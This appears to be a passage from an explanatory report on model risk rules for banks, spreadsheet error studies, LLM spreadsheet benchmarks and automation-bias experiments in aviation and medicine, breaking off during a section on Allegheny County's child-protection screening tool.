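Supervisors in other countries used SR 11-7 as a pattern, and Britain and Canada still apply their model rules to AI. In Britain, supervisory statement SS1/23 from the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, took effect in May 2024. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to limit the remaining risk. Under SS1/23, banks should also consider applying these controls to complex rule-based calculations that influence important decisions, even if they do not class them as models. A bank in the United States can treat similar software as outside SR 26-2.

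In 2025, Canada's banking supervisor published Guideline E-23, which takes effect in 2027 and has an even broader scope. According to CRA's summary, almost any algorithm that turns data into an output counts as a model, including machine learning that people cannot readily interpret. Under the guideline, a bank first adds the tool to its inventory and then decides how much checking it needs.

The Canadian definition avoids arguments about whether something is a model, but it makes the inventory longer and could bring back the box-ticking that American banks complained about. It doesn't solve the problem of how to validate a generative system, but it does require somebody to record the system and consider what could go wrong. The American definition saves banks this work for simple tools, at the risk that they overlook one that matters.

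### Do the rules reduce losses?

There is little direct evidence on whether SR 11-7 was worth its cost. When the agencies replaced it, they cited supervisory experience and industry feedback, but gave no figures for the losses it had prevented or the cost of following it.

Such figures would be hard to produce. Large banks all came under the 2011 guidance at about the same time, so there was no similar group without it to compare them with. Banks seldom publish the errors their reviewers catch, but the errors they miss sometimes become public scandals, so a record built from news reports will make the rules look worse than they are.

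This history offers only weak evidence about how well the guidance works. The OCC's guidance on validation was eight years old when the financial crisis peaked in 2008, and SR 11-7 was already in place when JPMorgan approved its VaR model. The guidance did not prevent serious failures in either case, but nobody knows how many other models reviewers corrected in the same years.

The 2026 change may allow a better comparison. Researchers could compare model errors at banks just above and just below $30 billion in assets, before and after April 2026. The banks would need to report errors consistently, including errors in spreadsheets and other tools that no longer count as models. The comparison would still be rough, because the threshold is flexible and larger banks can also relax their checks.

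## Experiments on finding errors in spreadsheets

People get roughly 1 to 5% of spreadsheet formulas wrong and are poor at finding the mistakes, yet American bank supervisors no longer apply their guidance on models to simple spreadsheet arithmetic. The evidence on these errors comes from field audits, in which outsiders check spreadsheets an organisation already uses, and from inspection experiments, in which people look for errors that a researcher has planted in a spreadsheet. Only the experiments show how many errors people missed.

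### Nine spreadsheets in ten

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has collected this research for many years. His *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) combined audits of 85 spreadsheets and reported errors in 94% of them. His earlier *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000) listed audits of 367 spreadsheets and reported errors in only 24%. British tax officials did most of the earlier audits, and they reported only errors large enough to require more tax. Panko left those audits out of the later total.

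The audits behind the 94% also counted different things. The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand counted spreadsheets whose results were off by at least 5%, while KPMG counted "major errors". Consultants who reviewed 30 project-finance models reported "issues" they had raised on first drafts, which the developers then revised six times on average. Without those 30 models, the share of spreadsheets with errors would still be 91%. But Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009), in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, calculated that the estimated share of wrong formulas would fall from 5.2% to 1.3%, based on only 13 spreadsheets.

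Powell and his colleagues at Dartmouth College then used a written procedure to do their own audit of 50 workbooks containing 270,722 formulas. They found at least one error in 47 of the workbooks (again 94%). The most common fault was a number typed straight into a formula. This usually does no immediate harm, but somebody may later update the number elsewhere and forget the formula. When the team counted only errors that produced wrong results, the share of workbooks with errors fell to 86% and the share of faulty formulas fell from 1.79% to 0.87%.

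The auditors could not ask the developers what a formula was for. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007) did interview developers in a separate study of 25 spreadsheets from five organisations, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*. They flagged 381 possible problems, but classed only 117 as errors after the interviews. Of these errors, 47 did not change any number, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell that happened to hold the right value.

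| Audit | Spreadsheets | What counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| British tax officials, 1992 | 273 | Errors requiring more tax | 11% |
| Coopers & Lybrand, 1997 | 23 | Results off by at least 5% | 91% |
| Powell and colleagues, 2009 | 50 | Any error or risky practice on their list | 94% |
| Same workbooks | 50 | Wrong results | 86% |
| Powell and colleagues, 2007 | 25 | Errors confirmed with the developer | 64% |
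| Same spreadsheets | 25 | Errors that changed a number | At most 44% |

The "nine in ten" figure is therefore a misleading measure of danger. It counts a workbook with one harmless slip the same as one with a wrong total. It also describes fairly large workbooks, since Powell and colleagues excluded very small ones, which they thought were common. Professional auditors interviewed in 2003 told Panko that about 5% of spreadsheets had serious errors. Even so, the largest error in the 25 spreadsheets was worth more than $100 million, and four errors changed a result by more than 100%.

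None of these samples was random. Pryor (2008), in *Correctness is not enough*, points out that the samples could be biased in either direction, because people may submit the spreadsheets they already distrust or the useful ones that colleagues have already checked. The auditors also missed errors. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) notes that the Dartmouth team spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each workbook, and the team thought its figures were almost certainly too low.

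Error rates also varied widely around the average. About half of the 50 workbooks had errors or risky practices in fewer than 2% of their formulas, but one had them in 28%. In the smaller study, a consulting company's five spreadsheets contained no errors. The importance of a spreadsheet didn't seem to predict its quality. A staff rota for a medical practice was nearly perfect, while a financial firm's spreadsheets for calculating billions of dollars in tax were confusing and full of mistakes.

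### How small error rates add up

A low error rate per formula can still make a large spreadsheet unreliable. If each formula has a probability *p* of being wrong, and mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one error in *n* formulas is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose a total depends on 100 linked formulas, each with a 1% chance of error. The probability that all of them are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one error is 63%.

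| Error rate per formula | 25 formulas | 100 formulas | 500 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, similar to well-tested software | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| 1%, similar to the Dartmouth audit | 22% | 63% | 99% |
| 3.9%, Panko's average for laboratory studies | 63% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

To bring the risk for 100 formulas below 5%, the builder would have to make fewer than one mistake in about 2,000 formulas.

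The assumption that errors are independent is too pessimistic for real workbooks. The 50 workbooks in the Dartmouth audit had an average of about 5,400 formulas, so at an error rate of 0.87% almost none should have been free of wrong results, but seven were. One reason is that people often copy a formula down a column, which makes the whole column right or wrong together. Each mistake in the audit affected about eight cells. Pryor therefore counts only unique formulas. The calculation also gives the chance of an error somewhere in the chain, which is higher than the chance of a wrong total because some errors have no effect and others cancel out.

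### How well people find planted errors

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, asked 60 undergraduates to search a spreadsheet containing eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. On average they found 63% of the errors alone and 83% in groups. The groups only pooled the errors their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had found. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) got almost the same figure, 81%, without any meetings, by combining the individual results of every possible trio of students.

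If every error were equally easy to find and people searched independently, three people would together find 95% of the errors (1 − 0.37³). The lower figure of 83% suggests that people tend to miss the same errors. About 73% of trios will still miss an error that only one person in ten notices.

At these detection rates, one inspector would reduce the chance of a remaining error in the earlier example of 100 formulas from 63% to about 31%, and a group of three would reduce it to about 16%. This assumes that inspectors correct everything they find and that every error is equally likely to be found.

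Other experiments gave similar results. Panko counted nine, with more than 1,000 participants and an average detection rate of 60%. *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996) reports one of them, in which 113 business students found about half of the eight errors in a one-page spreadsheet. Those who worked on paper found more errors than those who used a screen, but took longer. Students who could see the formulas did no better than students who saw only the numbers, so giving reviewers the formulas does not ensure that they will use them well.

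People are best at finding simple slips. Panko reports detection rates close to 90% only for typing mistakes and wrong cell references in short formulas. People find far fewer mistakes of logic, such as using the wrong method to calculate a cost, and far fewer omissions, which are hard to notice because there is no faulty cell to look at. In one exercise, students estimated the cost of building a wall with a crew of two, and many left out the number of workers, the days or the hours. In another, experienced developers searched for 14 errors of varying difficulty. The three hardest were each found by fewer than 10% of the developers, and nobody found all 14.

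Experience helps less than one might expect, although reviewers disagree about the evidence. According to *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), participants in a 1993 experiment by Galletta's group found 56% of errors. Accountants did slightly better than business students, but experienced spreadsheet users did no better than beginners. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, say that expertise in both accounting and spreadsheets helped participants in the same experiment. They also describe a later study in which experienced users found many more errors than novices. When participants in that study were taught about types of error, they noticed more bad practices but fewer wrong numbers.

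People who build spreadsheets are poor judges of their own accuracy. In an experiment that Panko described in 2000, people who had just built a spreadsheet gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that they had made a mistake, but 86% of them had made one. When the researchers later asked who thought they were among the 14% with no mistakes, well over half raised their hands. People this confident see little reason to have their work inspected again. Panko thinks organisations will probably need to spend 20 to 40% of development time on testing, a proportion that developers in one study thought was crazy.

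Powell and colleagues warn against applying laboratory results directly to offices. Most participants had no training in inspection, and the spreadsheets were small and unfamiliar. An office reviewer may recognize an absurd figure because last year's was half as large. But the participants knew they were looking for errors and often had little else to do, so they could also do better than a busy manager.

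Reviewers can avoid some of the weaknesses of reading formulas by also testing them. Entering inputs whose correct result was known would have exposed the wrong divisor in JPMorgan's risk model. Panko notes that testing takes a lot of work when a result depends on a long chain of formulas, because each formula may need a dozen or more test cases. Auditing software is not an easy substitute, since it found only 27% of the planted errors in one experiment.

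### Reinhart and Rogoff's paper on debt

The best-known spreadsheet error in economics is in *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published in 2010. They sorted 20 advanced economies by public debt and compared their growth from 1946 to 2009. Average annual growth was between 2.8% and 4.1% when debt was below 90% of gross domestic product (GDP), and −0.1% when it was above 90%. Politicians who wanted to cut public debt, including Paul Ryan, often cited the paper. Ryan cited it in the budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed in 2013.

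Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin could not reproduce Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's results from the public data, so they asked the pair for their working spreadsheet and received it in April 2013. A formula that should have averaged rows 30 to 49 stopped at row 44, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. In *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) put the correct average GDP growth at 2.2% for countries with public debt above 90% of GDP.

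The spreadsheet error caused only a small part of that difference. Herndon and colleagues also objected to Reinhart and Rogoff's choices to leave out some early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and to weight each country equally, regardless of how many years it spent above 90%.

| Calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| All available years, each with equal weight | 2.2% |
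| With the spreadsheet slip only | 1.9% |
| With the missing years only | 1.9% |
| With equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
| With the missing years and equal country weights | 0.3% |
| With both choices and the spreadsheet slip | 0.0% |
| With a copying error for New Zealand as well | −0.1% |

The slip lowered average growth by 0.3 percentage points, while the two choices, leaving out some years and giving each country equal weight, together lowered it by 1.9. The choices had such a large effect because of New Zealand. Without the missing years, its only year with debt above 90% of GDP was 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Seven countries remained in the group after the slip, so that one year made up a seventh of the average, the same share as Britain's 19 years, in which growth averaged 2.4%.

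Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the spreadsheet error at once. In *Errata* (2013), they agreed that it had lowered the average by about 0.3 points. They also added two missing years for New Zealand. With their own weighting, this raised the corrected average to 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on which historical data they used for the country.

Reinhart and Rogoff defended the rest of their method. In *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, Rogoff (2013) wrote that they had excluded data they still considered uncertain, and that weighting countries equally is normal in international finance because it prevents one country's peculiarities from dominating. He added that the critics had ignored both the paper's other estimates, including its preferred median, and a 2012 paper that gave an average of 2.3%. Reinhart and Rogoff also quoted the economist James Hamilton, who considered the charge of a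 deep flaw in their method "quite unjustified".

Arithmetic alone cannot settle the weighting dispute. Growth in one year is related to growth in the next, so 19 British years are not 19 independent pieces of evidence, as Herndon and colleagues acknowledge. But it is hard to justify giving them no more weight than a single bad year in New Zealand. Both sides find slower growth at high debt, but in the corrected figures average growth falls by only one percentage point, from 3.2% to 2.2%, when debt exceeds 90% of GDP. Neither calculation shows whether debt slows growth or slow growth increases debt.

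A reviewer who inspected the formulas could have found the missing rows, but most of the discrepancy had other causes. To find those, the reviewer also had to check which years were missing and recalculate the average with different weights. Readers of the published paper could not do either of these properly without the working file.

### AI systems that build and check spreadsheets

*Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) tested whether 20 AI models could find 12 errors planted in a simple spreadsheet about a computer-chip factory. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, while Microsoft's Copilot and another Google model found only four. The stronger models were generally good at finding logic errors, such as references to the wrong cells. Many models missed obviously odd numbers, and several overlooked a profit formula that left out fixed costs.

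People in the inspection experiments had more trouble finding logic errors than simple slips. If current models still have more trouble with slips, a person and a model could find more errors together than two people who miss the same ones. Someone would still have to deal with the false alarms. In the Dartmouth study, fewer than a third of the problems that trained auditors flagged turned out to be errors, and identifying which ones required the developers' knowledge.

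AI systems do worse on longer tasks. *SpreadsheetBench 2*, published in June 2026, tested them on complete business tasks, including financial modelling and debugging. The three best models had accuracies of 24 to 35%. Products designed for spreadsheets did no better than general models. On 30 particularly difficult tasks, the best of these products, Claude for Excel, scored 15.4%. The models were fairly good at making charts and laying out a basic structure, but weaker at complex logic and at diagnosing and correcting errors. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are better evidence of which tasks are difficult than of what the newest systems can do.

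These tests measured the models' own work, not how well people check it. The older experiments do not settle whether people check AI-built spreadsheets better or worse than human-built ones, because their participants searched sheets made by other people. Either result is plausible. Developers often miss their own omissions, and a person reviewing an AI's work does not have that blind spot. But the reviewer may have nobody to ask about a strange formula, and did not build the sheet, a process in which people correct many of their own slips.

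AI also changes the amount of checking needed. Inspectors of software code do best at about 100 lines an hour, in sessions of no more than about an hour. If the same pace suits spreadsheets, a workbook with 1,000 different formulas needs ten one-hour sessions, even if an AI system built it in a few minutes. At the average detection rate in the experiments, one person checking the whole workbook would still miss about 40% of the errors.

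## Experiments on automation bias

People who inspected spreadsheets in experiments knew there were errors to find. Someone who works with a decision tool usually sees its answer first, and nothing on the screen shows when that answer is wrong. Researchers have used flight simulators and hospital cases to measure what people do when the tool is wrong. Participants often miss problems they would have caught on their own, or follow advice that contradicts the evidence in front of them, even when the tool improves their work overall.

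Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid gave no warning. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite other information that contradicts it. Suppose a bank uses software to screen loan applications. A loan officer who overlooks a forged payslip because the software didn't flag it makes an omission error. If the software misreads an income of $50,000 as $5,000 and recommends refusing the loan, an officer who refuses it despite having the correct payslip makes a commission error.

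People can also rely on a tool too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes in its summary of this research that false alarms often cause disuse. Training that only makes people suspicious of a tool may replace misuse with disuse.

### Why supervising a machine is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote mainly about industrial plants, argued that automation leaves people with the hardest part of the work and weakens the skill they need to do it. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

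Taking over from a computer requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching a computer do this, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. The operator also has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual, without a recent sense of what the plant is doing. Operators of manual plants would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that sense.

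Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If the designers chose a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person and do it faster, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether it looks acceptable.

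Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, and that computers reach decisions by methods people can follow, even if those methods are less efficient. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

This is mostly an argument, and its evidence comes from plants and cockpits that run continuously. A loan officer does not monitor a dial for hours, but the loss of skill applies more widely. An officer who has followed a credit score for ten years may no longer be able to say what the score should have been.

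### The same flight with and without an aid

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published what Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) called the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes the experiment. Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick and press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge went into the red. There were 100 of these events.

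Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them the map and gauges were always right.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses without the aid | Correct responses with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
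| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Gave no warning | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | About 6 | 2.1 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

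The aid still improved their overall performance. It gained them about 11 correct responses where it was right and cost them about 6 where it failed. If *f* is the share of events on which the aid fails, in equal parts by silence and by wrong instructions, help and harm balance when

(1 − *f*) × 11.2/88 = *f* × 6.2/12,

which gives *f* ≈ 0.20. An aid that failed on fewer than one event in five would therefore be worth having, provided that people reacted to it in the same way and every event mattered equally. In a real cockpit, one missed engine fire outweighs any number of missed map markers.

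The students underestimated the aid's reliability, so blind faith does not explain these results. On average they thought its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Although they considered the aid unreliable, they apparently followed it because checking took effort. Skitka told Aviation Today that "people like to take short cuts." Students who said they had left responsibility for the map and gauges to the aid made more errors of both kinds, and those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer.

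Professional pilots made similar errors. During simulated flights, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire, then displayed a false engine-fire message. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

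Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, also found that pilots tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. A supervisor who asks an employee whether they checked the tool's answer may therefore get a sincere but wrong reply, so a record made at the time is better evidence.

### Which kinds of accountability helped

In a follow-up experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors of automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for speed or for the joystick task did not reduce these errors.

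Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots and found that it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only by examining the results afterwards, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

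An added demand for accountability may have changed little because most pilots already know that they are responsible for the aircraft. When an organisation names an accountable owner, what that person is accountable for probably matters more than the title. For example, a loan officer judged only on the number of applications processed has a reason not to check the software.

### Radiologists and wrong prompts

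Medical images suit these experiments because researchers can establish the right answer and then show the people reading them a wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The suggested grade was right for the first ten, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

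In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, once with a commercial AI product and once without it. Half of the scans contained a false alarm. The last two columns of the table show how often the radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm at the location of the false alarm.

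| Readers | Mammograms graded correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms graded correctly, wrong suggestion | Certain of no aneurysm, without AI | Certain of no aneurysm, with the false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both studies, but only the very experienced aneurysm readers were unaffected, and there were only three of them. Most readers in the aneurysm study were less certain to begin with than the table might suggest, as more than a third of the ratings made without AI expressed some doubt. The mammography study had no unaided readings, so part of its gap may exist because correct suggestions helped readers.

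The AI also helped readers in the aneurysm study. The inexperienced readers found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it, and the average reading time fell from 179 seconds to 136. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a finding by the AI even if they doubted it. More expertise would not remove this pressure, because it applies even when a radiologist already suspects that the AI is wrong.

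An AI tool's failure to flag cancers strongly affected readers in a pilot study that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published in July 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial tool. Readers caught 71% of the 14 cancers that the tool missed when they worked without it, and 39% when they used it. Eye-tracking cameras showed that their gaze also settled slightly less often on those images when they used the tool.

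False alarms did not cause the same harm: on 14 cases where the tool wrongly marked something suspicious, the share of readings that correctly cleared the patient rose from 21% to 39%. The tool gave each mark a score, and readers may have taken low scores as reassurance. This result conflicts with the aneurysm study, and the conflict is hard to resolve with so few readers and such difficult cases. The researchers advised vendors to focus on reducing missed cancers without adding prompts, which lengthened reading times.

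Some of the effect may have little to do with automation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy under either label. A colleague's wrong opinion could mislead a reviewer in much the same way.

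### Doctors with language models

The first trials of language models as diagnostic aids found signs of disuse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it. The doctors with access would have done better by copying the model's answers, although some may also have asked it poor questions.

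*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, that tested whether doctors would follow incorrect suggestions from an AI. The 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore suggestions from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

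The doctors offered ChatGPT advice with errors in three cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only those three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in each. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so scores probably fell further among those who read the bad advice.

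### Remedies that researchers have tested

The doctors in Pakistan show that people can still have automation bias after a general course on AI. There is better evidence for training people about automation bias itself, but it reduced only one kind of error. In a second flight experiment, Skitka tested several measures on 144 students. Those who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction lowered the average only to 3.3, which was not a significant improvement, and adding the word "Verify" to each message had no effect. None of these measures reduced omission errors.

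This makes sense because people can check a wrong instruction but have nothing to check when a warning is missing. Under European law, the people who oversee certain AI systems are expected to remain aware of automation bias, but on this evidence awareness will help mainly with bad recommendations. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a mammography pilot, tested a milder intervention and found that trying to shift radiologists' attitudes to AI beforehand made no significant difference to their errors.

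In the flight simulator, pairs of students, one as pilot and one as co-pilot, made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, and both students were watching the same aid. In Panko's spreadsheet experiment, groups did better than individuals, but each member had first searched alone. A second reader is probably most useful when they have not yet seen the tool's answer or the first reader's.

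In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose suggestions contained planted errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and traffic light for each case meant to show how far to trust the suggestion. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, but the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9, so the effect could be very small.

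The traffic light was based on the average rating from three other language models, so it was partly a second opinion. It can warn a doctor about a wrong answer only when the other models disagree with that answer. If they all make the same mistake, the light turns green and the doctor has even less reason to check. The trial also combined the benchmark figure with the case-by-case signal, so it does not show which of them helped.

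Explanations have mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked without AI. The gains from a diagnosis alone (5 points) and from a ranked list of five possible diagnoses (2.5 points) were not statistically significant.

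Radiologists who saw the ranked list followed the model's leading diagnosis in 63 to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The list resembles the way doctors normally reason, so its first item may have seemed carefully chosen. Spitzer and colleagues think that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists to spot errors. Their figures support this only weakly, because radiologists who saw the reasoning still followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time, much like those who saw only a diagnosis (25 to 31%). The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases against 75%, so some of the improvement came from better advice.

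*AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes an older experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice. *Trusting the Tool* cites research suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance if checking the answer is easy compared with working it out. A calculation that shows each step meets this condition, but a forecast of house prices may not, even if its explanation is fluent.

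The same paper cites evidence that people are less likely to rely on AI uncritically if they must decide before they see its recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) shows how much AI can still influence people who decide first. Pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across an important threshold to the AI's side. These changes corrected 29 errors and introduced 38.

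Those 38 cases make up about 7% of the 560 assessments. That understates how often people gave in to bad advice, because the total includes assessments where the AI was right. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The figures do not show how the experts would have done if they had seen the AI's estimate first.

Judging first also gives people some of the practice that Bainbridge thought they needed, and the recorded first judgement lets an organisation count how often staff abandoned a right answer. But it takes time, and the radiologists who saved 43 seconds a scan by looking at the AI's marks first would probably lose much of that saving if they judged first. The order may also matter less to final accuracy than one might hope. In a 2026 randomized trial described in *AI Consilium*, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional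 resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

A simpler measure is to make corrections easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. A loan officer who can accept a score with one click but must write a paragraph to override it has the same incentive to leave errors uncorrected.

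### When the tool is rarely wrong

Planted errors are frequent in these experiments. The aid failed on 12% of events in the flight simulator and on 30% of the mammograms in the main test by Dratsch and colleagues. In the trials with ChatGPT, half of the cases contained an error. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against generalizing the mammography figures directly to practice, partly because errors were so frequent and partly because the AI system was simulated.

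Researchers plant errors because real ones can be too rare to study. If a tool is wrong once in 1,000 cases, they would need about 100,000 cases to see how people handle 100 errors. But frequent errors probably make people more alert. Students who thought the flight aid was often wrong followed it less, and Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring a system that had worked well for a long time. People may therefore catch a smaller share of errors at work than in an experiment, but still accept fewer wrong answers overall because the tool makes fewer errors. For example, people who follow 40% of the wrong answers from a tool that is wrong 30% of the time accept 12 wrong answers per 100 cases, compared with an average of 0.8 if they follow 80% of the wrong answers from a tool that is wrong 1% of the time.

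A tool with few errors overall can still be wrong in most of its warnings. Kim and colleagues put the prevalence of brain aneurysms at about 2%. Suppose an AI system examines 1,000 people, finds 95% of the aneurysms and clears 95% of the healthy patients. It will flag 19 of the 20 people with an aneurysm and 49 of the 980 without one, so 72% of its alarms are false. It will clear 932 people and be wrong about one of them. A radiologist who learns from experience will come to doubt the alarms and trust the negative results. That makes the radiologist more likely to ignore the warnings (disuse) and to overlook the one aneurysm that the system missed (an omission error). The same applies to software that looks for fraud or for loans about to default.

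Experiments may also exaggerate the problem, because participants have less at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts working in their own field found much weaker evidence or none. Low motivation can't be the whole explanation, though, because wrong suggestions also strongly affected the mammography readers, who were experts at a familiar task.

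Evidence from real work is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial with real patients in which researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. They took this as evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot. The trial does not show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong. Records of mistaken risk scores at a child-protection agency can help to show how people respond to a tool's errors.

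Most of these experiments also gave people something to check the aid against. The students had accurate gauges, and the radiologists had the image. A bank manager reading a forecast of next year's losses has no such check, and can do little to verify the forecast without an independent estimate or a way to test the model. An organisation could add cases with known errors to everyday work and count how many of the errors staff catch. But Bainbridge thought artificially increasing a computer's failures was a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. Separate practice sessions avoid that problem, but if staff know that a session contains errors, it measures how well they search for them rather than whether they would have thought to look.

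## Child-protection screening in Allegheny County: what staff did with wrong scores

In 2016 and 2017, a software fault caused the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to show workers some wrong risk scores. The workers were handling real reports and did not know about the fault, whereas experimenters had warned the students in the flight simulator that their aid could fail. The hotline workers followed wrong scores less often than correct ones. But sales forecasters and bail judges often make a model's answers worse when they override it.

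### How workers use the score

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When somebody reports a concern about a child, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which sends an investigator to the family. The county's Department of Human Services must investigate reports of abuse, including physical and sexual abuse (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), but workers have a choice about reports of a more general risk of harm.

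*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version of the tool, which combined two statistical models. One estimated the chance that a child would later be placed outside the home, and the other estimated the chance of another report about the child. The developers fitted both models to reports from 2010 to 2014. The inputs came from county records on everyone connected with the report, including past child-welfare cases, public benefits, criminal justice and mental health. The tool converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score for any child in the report. If a child scored 18 or more for placement outside the home, the tool also displayed a "mandatory screen-in" flag. A worker could still screen out the report with a supervisor's approval.

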